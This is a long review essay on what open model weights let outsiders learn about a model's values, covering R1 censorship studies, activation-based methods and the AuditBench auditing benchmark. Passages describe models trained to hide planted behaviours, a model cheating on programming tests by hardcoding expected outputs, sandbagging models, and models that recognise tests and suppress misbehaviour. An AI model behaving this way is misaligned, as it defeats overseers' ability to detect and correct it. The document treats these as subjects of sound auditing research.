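Suppose a published model has a fault in its values. The chance that someone looks for it is 0.5, the chance that a person who looks will find it is 0.4, and the chance that a discovery leads to a correction that reaches users is 0.3. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the chain weakens:

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.06.$$

Users get a corrected model 6% of the time. The table shows how improving one link at a time would change this.

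| Link | Invented chance | Result if the chance rises by 0.1 | Result if the link never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone looks | 0.5 | 7.2% | 12% |
| They find the fault | 0.4 | 7.5% | 15% |
| A correction reaches users | 0.3 | 8.0% | 20% |

Correction is the weakest of the three steps, so improving it would help most. Publishing weights mainly helps with the other two, because more people can look for faults and they have better tools for finding them. If ten groups each had an independent 0.2 chance of looking for and finding the fault, at least one would succeed about 89% of the time. Users would still get a correction only about 27% of the time, and adding more groups could not raise this above 30%. Real groups would do worse because they tend to use the same tests and miss the same faults.

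A fault in a hosted model is harder for outsiders to find but more likely to be corrected once found. Suppose outsiders who look for the fault without the weights have only a 20% chance of finding it, but a discovery leads to a correction 60% of the time because the host doesn't have to wait for users to adopt an update. If the chance that someone looks is still 50%, the overall chance of a correction is again 6%.

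However, publishing a model's weights gives users a second way to get it corrected. If the host of a closed model disagrees with a criticism, its customers can only complain or leave. With an open-weight model, a hospital or a newspaper can fine-tune its own copy without the developer's consent. This helps that organisation's users, but everyone else keeps the original until someone gives them a better version.

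Finding a fault can also be useful even if nobody corrects it. Lambert and colleagues hope that users will be able to choose a model that matches their preferences, and users need only reliable information about each model to do that. In the invented example, someone finds the fault 20% of the time, more than three times as often as users get a correction. The argument is therefore stronger if its aim is informed choice, provided the findings reach users and they have other models to choose from.

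### Knowing a model's values is not proof of safety

How accurately outsiders know a model's values is a separate question from how much harm the model can do. An auditor might confirm that a model follows its charter closely and still not show that it is safe, because the charter could contain bad principles, or a user could trick a model that usually follows good ones into helping with a crime. A model with openly biased political views, on the other hand, might pose little danger.

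Open weights make this distinction more important because the model an auditor examines may not be the one that causes harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes open-weight models as easier to study for safety research but open to tampering. A worst-case assessment therefore has to consider what a model could do after malicious fine-tuning, which can't be determined by checking the original model's values. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes the methods for measuring the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI as nascent.

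The letter's signatories quickly conclude that openness brings safety, and Amodei disagrees with them mainly about this. In a reply on Anthropic's website, he agrees that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he wants safety testing before release to settle such questions. None of these objections counts against using weights to check which values a developer put into a model.

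### Commercial interests

Many of the people arguing about open weights have money at stake. Shepard notes that wider adoption of AI through open-weight models could increase chip sales for companies like Nvidia, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access to models that only they control. Constantin (2026) writes in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the three most prominent companies that did not sign the letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have the most to gain from a crackdown.

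That explanation soon became less clear-cut. OpenAI and Google signed within days, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports, although both offer mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei denies wanting to protect its business and writes that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

The researchers have affiliations too. Lambert worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models. Kapoor and colleagues' paper had 25 authors, including employees of Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative. These ties are a reason to check their claims, but they don't make the claims false.

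A company's commercial interests also affect how much of the chain it has reason to support. Nvidia can sell chips to people who run a published model whether or not anyone examines the model's values. A company that sells hosted access has a reason to fix a fault that drives customers away, but little reason to help outsiders find it. Neither kind of company reliably pays for independent audits, so someone else may have to fund them.

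## What outsiders can learn from the weights of a tuned model

A researcher who has downloaded a tuned model can question it without the host's filters, read its activations as it answers, and compare it with its base model. Researchers have used these methods to find censored topics, planted biases and, in one model, a preference for cats. The methods work well on values that affect many answers or that came from a narrow round of fine-tuning, but much less well on behaviour that a model was trained to hide.

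### Testing a version that does not change

The simplest inspection requires only the weights and a list of questions. A researcher runs the model with no system prompt, or with one of their own, asks each question many times in several wordings, and counts the answers. Anyone else can repeat the test on the same weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) warns that whoever holds the weights can also switch off any filter outside the model. This helps people who want harmful answers, but it also lets a researcher tell which refusals come from the weights and which from a filter.

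Rare behaviour is easy to miss. Suppose a model slants one answer in every 1,000. The chance that 500 randomly chosen questions all miss the slant is

$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61,$$

and it takes about 3,000 questions to bring that chance down to 5%. Even 3,000 won't help if the behaviour depends on something that none of the questions mention. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted behaviours of this kind in test models. One of their models gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. A questionnaire that never mentions the user's employer would not detect this at any length.

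*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) reports growing evidence that sufficiently capable models can recognise when they are being tested and hold back misbehaviour during the test. A long run of harmless answers from such a model is weak evidence that it is harmless, and repeating the test doesn't make that evidence stronger.

### The topics DeepSeek-R1 avoids

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and users can read both. In 2025 several groups mapped the political topics on which R1 refuses to answer or gives slanted answers. R1 probably does this because of China's rules for AI services.

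Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested R1 through DeepSeek's own API. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organisation that archives material censored in China, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each. Twelve topics got no answer, with the API rejecting four with an error message and returning an empty reply to the other eight. For another 72, R1's reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires.

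To look for slant, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, and had it write the answer that the reasoning seemed to lead to. R1's actual answers tended to leave out references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation. Because the researchers used the API, they could not easily tell how much of this came from the weights and how much from DeepSeek's service. The error messages clearly came from the service, but the empty replies could have come from either.

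Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, report that R1 still censors its answers when people run it privately, so at least part of the censorship is in the weights. They gathered questions on 96 sensitive subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded any question that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, since most models would refuse those, and kept the roughly 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a scripted statement favourable to China in 97.3% of these cases, and refused outright in the rest.

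That collection contains only censored questions, so it can't show how often R1 censors a subject. To measure this, Naseh and colleagues generated 30 new questions on each of the 96 subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions for 66 of the subjects. Even on the Great Leap Forward, one of the least censored subjects, it censored two thirds of them.

These rates are far higher than Qiu and colleagues' 84 topics out of 646, or 13%. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group counted as censorship, which can matter as much as an auditor's access to the model. A scripted statement that Taiwan has always belonged to China mentions Taiwan, so it would pass a keyword test, but Naseh and colleagues would count it as censorship.

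The language of the questions matters too. When Naseh and colleagues translated their collection, R1 censored 99.6% of the questions in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. Some drop was likely because they had chosen questions that were censored in English, but a tester who used only Farsi would still have found less censorship.

Both groups started from subjects already known to be sensitive in China. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a crawler that does not need to be given any. It writes the opening words of the model's reply so that the model continues with a list of subjects it avoids. It then tests each subject with several ordinary requests, keeps the subjects for which the model refuses at least half of them, and uses those subjects to search for more.

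To measure how much the crawler misses, Rager and colleagues tested it on Tülu 3. They already knew what this model refuses, because the Allen Institute had published the data used to train it to refuse 36 kinds of request. The crawler found 83% of them, though asking the model what it refuses found 77%. Direct questions did much worse on a 70-billion-weight version of R1, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama on R1's output. The crawler found subjects this model refused to discuss that direct questions had missed, including protests, human rights and the Chinese political system.

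Naseh and colleagues also tested their whole collection on a 70-billion-weight Llama version of R1 and found censorship in only 0.15% of its answers. The two results are hard to reconcile. A crawler that searches for refusals will find more of them than a fixed list of questions will, but the original R1 had censored every question on this list. The difference may come partly from how each group ran the model.

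Rager and colleagues found that rounding a model's weights to fewer digits, which people often do to save memory, can change which topics the model refuses. They examined R1-1776, a version of R1 that the search company Perplexity AI had retrained to remove the censorship. The rounded copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the full-precision copy refused none. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API had been serving the rounded copy, a problem it had fixed by 8 April 2025. Perplexity had tested the full-precision copy during development, so it missed refusals that its customers encountered. An outside auditor who downloads only the full-precision file could miss them too.

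### Reading activations

A researcher can also look for a trait in the model's activations. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced one way to do this, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on preference training, describes. The researcher starts with a description of a trait, such as flattery, and an automated procedure collects activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that do not. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

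$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}.$$

In an invented example with only two numbers per activation, suppose the average is (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for the others. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector (2, 0), so flattery shows up only in the first number. A new answer with the activation (2.5, 4) looks fairly flattering because 2.5 is closer to 3 than to 1. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Researchers can monitor the trait with the vector, or suppress it by subtracting a multiple of the vector from the activations.

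This method only finds traits that someone thought to describe. A vector for flattery will not reveal a bias towards a government. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem by listing whichever features are active, but someone must work out what they mean. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a model that expressed scepticism whenever a user discussed specific laws on AI. The agent identified the bias in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, asked the model about AI policy, and identified the bias in 8 of 16 attempts.

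The same tool failed on a model that cheated at impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers the tests expected. One of its features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

Changing activations can also create false leads. When Sheshadri and colleagues pushed the models' activations in a direction associated with honesty, the models often falsely confessed to misconduct, and the agent wasted time investigating these confessions.

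Activations may also help with models that recognise tests. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* proposes training a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether the model is being tested or is in real use. If the classifier does better than chance, the model has the information it would need to behave differently in the two settings, though this doesn't show that it uses that information.

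### Comparing a tuned model with its base

When a tuned model and its base give different answers, the gap could be due to chance. Take an invented case in which a researcher puts the same 500 questions about a political view to both models. The base model endorses the view 52% of the time and the tuned model 71%. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its chance variation) is

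$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{500} + \frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{500}} \approx 0.030,$$

or about 3 points. The gap of 19 points is more than six times as large, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 25 points. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation. If the researcher prompted both models in the same way, the training between the two versions almost certainly changed the answers to these questions.

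The calculation assumes that each question is a separate piece of evidence. If the list is really 50 questions in ten wordings each, and each model gives the same answer to all ten wordings of a question, the researcher has only 50 pieces of evidence. The standard error then rises to about 9.5 points, and the confidence interval runs from almost zero to 38 points.

Even a solid gap doesn't show which stage of training caused the change or whether the developer intended it. The tuned model gave 95 more endorsements than the base model, which could mean that 95 answers changed to endorsements, or that 170 did and 75 changed the other way. The base model's 52% is also the less reliable figure, because base models answer questions inconsistently. A shift in values is not necessarily a fault. If the view being endorsed is that childhood vaccines are safe, the tuned model has moved towards the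 evidence.

Minder and colleagues compared activations instead of answers. They ran each tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of web text that had nothing to do with the tuning. Halfway through each model's layers, they measured how the activations differed at each of the first five tokens, then averaged over all the texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right).$$

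Here $h_{i,j}$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $i$, and $N$ is 10,000. Averaging tends to cancel out differences that depend on a particular text, leaving what the tuning added to the activations regardless of the text.

The researchers then turned this average into words in two ways. They listed the tokens it most resembles, and they added a scaled-up copy of it to the tuned model's activations while the model wrote. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the list included "culinary". When the researchers added the scaled-up average and asked that model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cake-baking method.

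Minder and colleagues gave these activation results to an agent running on GPT-5, which had to work out what 33 tuned models had learned. The agent could also send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the general aim of the tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. When graded on finer details, the agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models with the activation results and 1% without them.

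Most of these tests compared the tuned model with the assistant model that the researchers had tuned further. In a smaller test, comparing it with the base model worked about as well, even though that difference also includes all the ordinary assistant training. This is useful because an outsider may have only the base model to compare against.

The method worked because the tuning was narrow. Every training example was about the same subject, so the model learned to represent that subject all the time. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary assistant training, which covers many subjects. Adding unrelated text to the narrow training data also weakened the traces, and once there was as much unrelated text as tuning material, no agent scored above 2 out of 5 on average. The method is therefore much better at detecting narrow tuning than at explaining the general tendencies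 of an assistant trained on millions of varied conversations.

One of the 33 models came from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), which reports that models can pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues had trained a small Qwen model on sequences of numbers, and it acquired a preference for cats. "Cat" and "kitty" were among the top tokens in the activation comparison, and the agent identified the preference without prompting the model. Outsiders could therefore learn something from the weights that they would have missed in the published data, which contained only numbers. But this is one model, and its tuning was as narrow as the others'. If a trait came from a small part of a large and varied dataset, both the data and the activations might look normal.

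### Does an audit need the weights?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a model and reading its outputs. A model has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor with only black-box access must guess which ones matter, and those guesses bias the result. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the test can also correct the answers it covers without fixing the cause of the bias.

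With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, which makes searching for failures much more efficient. Fine-tuning the model can also bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the developer's data, documentation and internal test results, because auditors can't learn from the weights why the developer made the decisions that produced them.

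*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on black-box access, calling it the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests show how the system would behave in practice, whereas a test on the weights alone leaves out the prompts and filters that customers encounter. This is a good reason to test the hosted system as well. But those prompts and filters make it harder to identify the values the developer trained into the model.

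*AuditBench* compares auditing tools experimentally. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and withholding information from users who might harm animals. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to disclose it, which made 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

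| Tool the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the opening words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
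| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools did not look inside the model. Tools that did, such as sparse autoencoders, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against disclosure. These results seem to contradict Casper and colleagues.

Having the weights can help even with tools that don't read a model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues class the three best tools as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs, but each requires control over the exact text the model receives, including the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Many hosts don't allow this. Rager and colleagues note that most popular APIs, including those for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok, don't let customers supply the start of an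 answer, although Anthropic's API allowed it for the Claude model they tested. Someone who holds the weights can always supply it. For now, the main advantage of the weights may be this freedom to run the model in unusual ways, more than the ability to read its activations.

The helper model also made a large difference. Without one, the same three tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two thirds of the investigations that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it. Better auditing agents might therefore learn more from the same access, including access to activations.

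Casper and colleagues propose that developers let auditors run any analysis they like, either through a secure interface that prevents them from copying the weights or in a secure research facility, with legal agreements to protect confidential information. A developer could then face a thorough audit while keeping its weights private, so their argument does not by itself favour publication. But when the weights are public, the developer no longer chooses the auditors. Researchers did not need DeepSeek's permission to map the topics that R1 censors, and the company seems unlikely to have invited them to do it.

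### Behaviours that stay hidden

How well an audit works depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. In *AuditBench*, some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against disclosure. The agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of investigations of these models, averaged over all the tools. For models that learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training, the figure was 22.2%. On these harder models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than about 2 points.

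A low success rate means that finding nothing provides little reassurance. Suppose, as an invented starting point, that 10% of models have a hidden behaviour, and that audits never raise false alarms. If an audit detects the behaviour 22.2% of the time, the chance that a model has one after a clean result is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.778}{0.1 \times 0.778 + 0.9} \approx 0.08.$$

The audit has lowered the chance only from 10% to 8%. With a detection rate of 58%, the best in the table, the chance would fall to about 4.5%. Real audits also produce false alarms. The agent in *AuditBench* made ten guesses about each model, and a real auditor would have to work out which, if any, was right.

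Teams of people have done better in at least one experiment. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often people would succeed in general.

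*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar game in which one team of auditors examined ten models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability. The auditors could not identify the underperforming models with black-box access alone. Several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, later looked promising, but the researchers tried them only when they already knew which models were underperforming, so the paper doesn't estimate how often an audit would succeed. The researchers also judged that people were still better than automated agents at detection, so a skilled team may be able to achieve higher rates than those in *AuditBench*.

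The models in *AuditBench* may be unusually easy to audit, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in a separate, narrow round of fine-tuning. They acknowledge this and warn that behaviour that emerges more diffusely in training may be harder to find.

Standard tests of ability are unlikely to reveal censorship added by fine-tuning. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the result. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, but its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. It also began to censor related subjects and sometimes skipped its reasoning on unrelated ones, but someone would have had to look for these signs to notice them.

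An outsider who finds a refusal may still not know why the model refuses. Rager and colleagues note that their crawler cannot distinguish a refusal the developer trained on purpose from one the model generalised from other examples. A researcher needs the training data to tell them apart.

### Cost at the largest sizes

Most of these experiments used fairly small models. Minder and colleagues studied models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and the models in *AuditBench* had at most 70 billion. The largest open-weight models are many times bigger, and Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. An auditor would need at least 20 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights. To compare K3 with its base model, the auditor would need a second set of processors or would have to run the two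 models in turn.

Researchers already avoid the cost of running large models in ways that give up some of the benefits of open weights. Naseh and colleagues ran the smaller versions of R1 on one to four processors, but they tested DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They therefore depended on a host even though V3's weights were free to download. Depending on a host is still better than depending on the developer, because an auditor who distrusts one host's copy of an open-weight model can try another's.

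Shared facilities can help with work on activations. Rager and colleagues used the NDIF, a research platform that provides access to models' internals. Researchers who use it don't have to buy their own hardware, but they can study only the models it runs.

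## What the weights do not reveal

An auditor with unlimited computing power could describe a tuned model's behaviour in detail and still not know why it behaves that way. The researchers who mapped the topics DeepSeek-R1 avoids could only infer that China's rules were the reason. DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples might show whether that inference is right, but the download does not include them. A typical release of weights leaves out five records that bear on a model's values.

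| Missing record | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|
| Training and preference data | Which examples gave the model a particular view? |
| Who wrote or rated the examples | Whose judgement did the model learn to follow, and how far did those people agree? |
| The constitution or rating instructions | Did the developer intend the behaviour? |
| Versions the developer rejected | What alternatives did the developer see and turn down? |
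| Use after release | Whom do the model's values affect, and in what situations? |

The record of how much raters disagreed can be lost before training starts. Suppose 11 people compare two answers about assisted dying and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. A 6 to 5 vote and a unanimous vote produce the same preference pair. Even someone who has both the weights and the preference pairs can't tell that the raters were almost evenly divided.

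Rejected versions matter because developers choose which version to release. Suppose a developer trains ten versions that follow its charter equally well, but their test scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3 points above the average. If the developer reports only that score, the model looks more faithful to the charter than it is. An outsider with the weights can correct the figure by testing the model on new questions, but still won't know whether the developer picked that version for its values or its math skills. The Apertus team did explain such a choice when it released its larger model without the charter stage.

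### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models, with one point available for each of 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and the policies that govern it. Several correspond to the missing records. One covers the instructions a company gives people who write training data, another how it pays and protects those workers, and a third which behaviours the model should allow, restrict or refuse.

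The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the test. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four were in the bottom half. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and some stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. In 2024 Meta listed the kinds of content it had tried to restrict in Llama 2, including help with crime, hateful material and unqualified medical advice. It gave no such list for Llama 4. Stanford HAI notes in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) that Meta also published no technical report for the model. Llama 4's weights are public, but outsiders have less documentation to check them against than they had for Llama 2.

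The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) still uses its figures. The table groups the companies by whether they published their main model's weights. The averages and medians are calculated from the published scores.

| Release | Scores | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight (5) | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 50.0 | 32 |
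| Closed (8) | Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 34.9 | 37 |

Open-weight developers score higher on transparency than closed ones on average, and Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that they lead in every domain. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole lead. The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average about 30, which is below the closed companies' average, and the closed companies also have the higher median. Wan and colleagues call these three arguably the most prominent open developers of 2025, so someone who downloads a popular open model is likely to get one from a company that discloses little beyond the weights.

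The comparison also slightly favours open developers, because one of the 100 points is for publishing weights. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) contains a similar warning about its own comparison of releases, where the availability of data and code affects both a model's classification and its score.

Alibaba and DeepSeek may have scored low because they did not submit reports. The researchers instead searched public documents, with a Chinese speaker's help. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average, partly because they used them to reveal new information. But members of the public must also rely on public documents to learn about Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models, and Meta scored only 31 even though it wrote its own report.

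A total score is a rough guide to transparency about values, because a company can earn many of its points for subjects like energy use and security. DeepSeek and Meta each earned three of the four points for policy on model behaviour. They each earned one point on the five indicators for properties of training data, such as its size, languages and subjects. AI21 Labs earned none on those five indicators, despite its high total.

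Publishing weights makes usage data harder to collect, because a developer can study conversations on its own service but can't see what people do with copies they run on their own machines. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all scored zero on usage data, while Anthropic scored 60%, partly because it published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude. The difficulty of tracking copies only partly explains the zeros, since all three companies also run chat services whose use they could have described.

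### What a fully open release adds

Only IBM, of the 13 companies, described its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, and only IBM released code for training its model. The Index leaves out universities and non-profits, so it has no scores for OLMo, Tülu 3 or Apertus.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rates the transparency of 39 models, including Apertus, using 21 questions based on the documentation requirements of the EU's AI Act. The 70-billion-weight Apertus came first with 38 points out of 42, against an average of 26.9. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models and two of Meta's small Llama models scored 31, although neither company has published their training data. A model can therefore score fairly well even if outsiders cannot trace its views to the training examples behind them.

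Tracing a view requires an experiment that only the training data makes possible. Let $D$ be a group of training examples and $p$ the share of test questions on which the model behaves in a certain way. The effect of those examples is

$$\text{effect}(D) = p_{\text{with } D} - p_{\text{without } D}.$$

The 3.7 million example conversations used for Apertus 1.5 include roughly 16,000 refusals. In a hypothetical result, the model refuses 40% of questions about euthanasia after training on all the conversations, and 12% when someone repeats that training stage without the refusals. The refusals then account for 28 percentage points, and the remaining 12 have some other source. Outsiders can't separate the two using the weights alone or the published checkpoints, because the model learned from the refusals and the other conversations in the same stage. They can test whether the model would still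 hold a view without certain examples only when the developer publishes the data and the recipe.

Two training runs on the same data can differ by chance, so the experiment requires several runs on each dataset. Google DeepMind's team often found that a trait remained after they removed the obvious examples, which rules out one cause but doesn't identify the right one. Repeating a fine-tuning stage on a model with 8 billion weights is realistic for a well-funded laboratory, but few groups could repeat pre-training on trillions of tokens.

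Someone should also verify the published data, since a developer could leave out an embarrassing part. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) lists ways to check a fully transparent model. Users can compare digital fingerprints of the weights and data, read the training code, search the data for particular content, and retrain part of the model to see whether the result roughly matches. These checks would probably expose a large substitution, but a few hundred missing examples would be harder to notice, and datasets that small can change a model's values.

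The Allen Institute has applied much the same post-training recipe to Llama, producing Tülu 3, and to its own OLMo models, whose earlier training data is public. If a political leaning appears in both Tülu 3 and the tuned OLMo models, the recipe is the more likely source, but if it appears only in Tülu 3, the most likely source is Llama's undisclosed training.

Apertus also includes a written statement of intent, so a reader can compare what the team wanted with what it taught the model and what the model learned. The record is still incomplete, because Alibaba has not published the training data for Qwen, the model that scored the Apertus preference pairs.

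### A constitution without the weights

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, but both keep the weights of their main models private, which is the reverse of DeepSeek's approach. In the Index, Anthropic earned all four points for policy on model behaviour and OpenAI earned three, but neither earned any for the properties of its training data.

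These documents state which values the company intends. If a constitution requires balanced treatment of a political dispute and the hosted model repeatedly favours one side, a journalist needs only an account and a list of questions to show the breach. A reader of DeepSeek-R1's answers can identify a slant but has no comparable document from DeepSeek to compare them with.

Good results are harder to interpret, because a system prompt or a filter may be responsible for them. Customers also can't confirm that the published text is the one the company uses in training, or measure how much it contributes to the results. Routine training may account for most of them, as it did for the larger Apertus model, but outsiders can't inspect Claude or ChatGPT to find out.

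A constitution is therefore most useful for judging whether the developer intended a behaviour, and weights are most useful for judging whether the behaviour comes from the model itself. For an ordinary user, a readable statement of intended values may be more useful than the weights. It is also much cheaper to publish and carries almost none of the risks of releasing a capable model. A developer that thinks its weights are too dangerous to release can still publish its constitution, and one that has already released its weights has even less reason to keep its constitution private.

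### How derivative models lose the record

Even a well-documented model can lose its history once other people modify it. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. To examine documentation, they asked trained annotators to describe 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads.

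| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with disclosed and available training data | 79.3% | 39.8% |
| Models with undisclosed training data | 9.8% | 43.1% |
| Models with no documented licence | 17.3% | 31.2% |

Longpre and colleagues describe this as a sharp decline in transparency. Some of the decline probably reflects a change in what people download. Models that encode text for searching or sorting, many of them from research groups, dominated the earlier period, and generative models became more popular later. The figures also cover image and speech models, so they don't measure chatbots in particular. The paper counts models with disclosed data as truly open source, which is a looser standard than the Open Source Initiative's, since the Initiative also asks for the training code.

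Suppose developer A publishes a model, B fine-tunes it to be less preachy, C fine-tunes B's version for role-play, and D compresses the result so that it runs on a laptop. With $\theta$ for the weights at each step, and D's compressed numbers converted back to the original format,

$$\theta_D - \theta_A = (\theta_B - \theta_A) + (\theta_C - \theta_B) + (\theta_D - \theta_C).$$

Someone who has all four models can measure each developer's contribution. If B's version has disappeared, or D's page doesn't say whose model D compressed, only the total change can be measured. Many combinations of changes add up to the same total, so nobody can tell from the weights who added what. A user who finds a bias in D's model won't know whether to complain to A, B, C or D.

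The record also becomes less likely to be complete with each step. If the documentation for each of B, C and D has a hypothetical 70% chance of naming the starting model and describing the changes, the chance of a complete record is $0.7^3$, or about 34%.

Steps like D's are common. Among models created in the year to August 2025, groups such as lmstudio-community, which mainly repackage other people's models, received over 22% of downloads. Compression can change a model's behavior, and it brought back political refusals in Perplexity's version of R1. Hugging Face's records often lacked information about which models derived from which, so Longpre and colleagues had to pay people to trace this, and did so only for the most popular models. For the rest, users depend on what each developer wrote. *What Carries Forward?* cites research by Pepe and colleagues (2026) that found persistent gaps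 in what model pages say about datasets, bias, licensing and terms of use.

A model can also inherit values from another model by training on its answers, even if the two do not share weights. The Index counts such teacher models among the dependencies a company should disclose, and seven of the 13 companies disclosed theirs.

### Openwashing, and why developers withhold data

Critics accuse some companies of "openwashing", or calling a model open and benefiting from the label while withholding what others would need to study or rebuild it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supports part of the charge. It examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Beside this result, the report prints the ten criteria of the Initiative's older definition for software, which does not cover training data,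 so the finding makes sense only under the newer definition for AI. Mozilla separately praises a Swiss consortium for releasing weights, data and code, so the consortium's model is presumably not among the 16.

Licences can mislead as well. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of Mistral Medium 3.5, which uses a modified permissive licence with an exception based on revenue.

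The charge is unfair to a company that claims only that its model is open-weight. It has more force against companies that defend open weights on transparency grounds. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the 2026 open letter in favour of open weights. A year earlier, Microsoft and Nvidia had declined to take part in the Index, and Meta's score had fallen by 29 points.

Developers have several reasons for keeping data private. *Can Open Be Too Open?* describes the legal risk of publishing text scraped from the internet, which can include copyrighted work and personal details. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. In response, some developers publish most of their data and withhold the rest. Google told the Index team that details about its training data could help people poison that data with harmful material, and that figures on computing power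 could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators.

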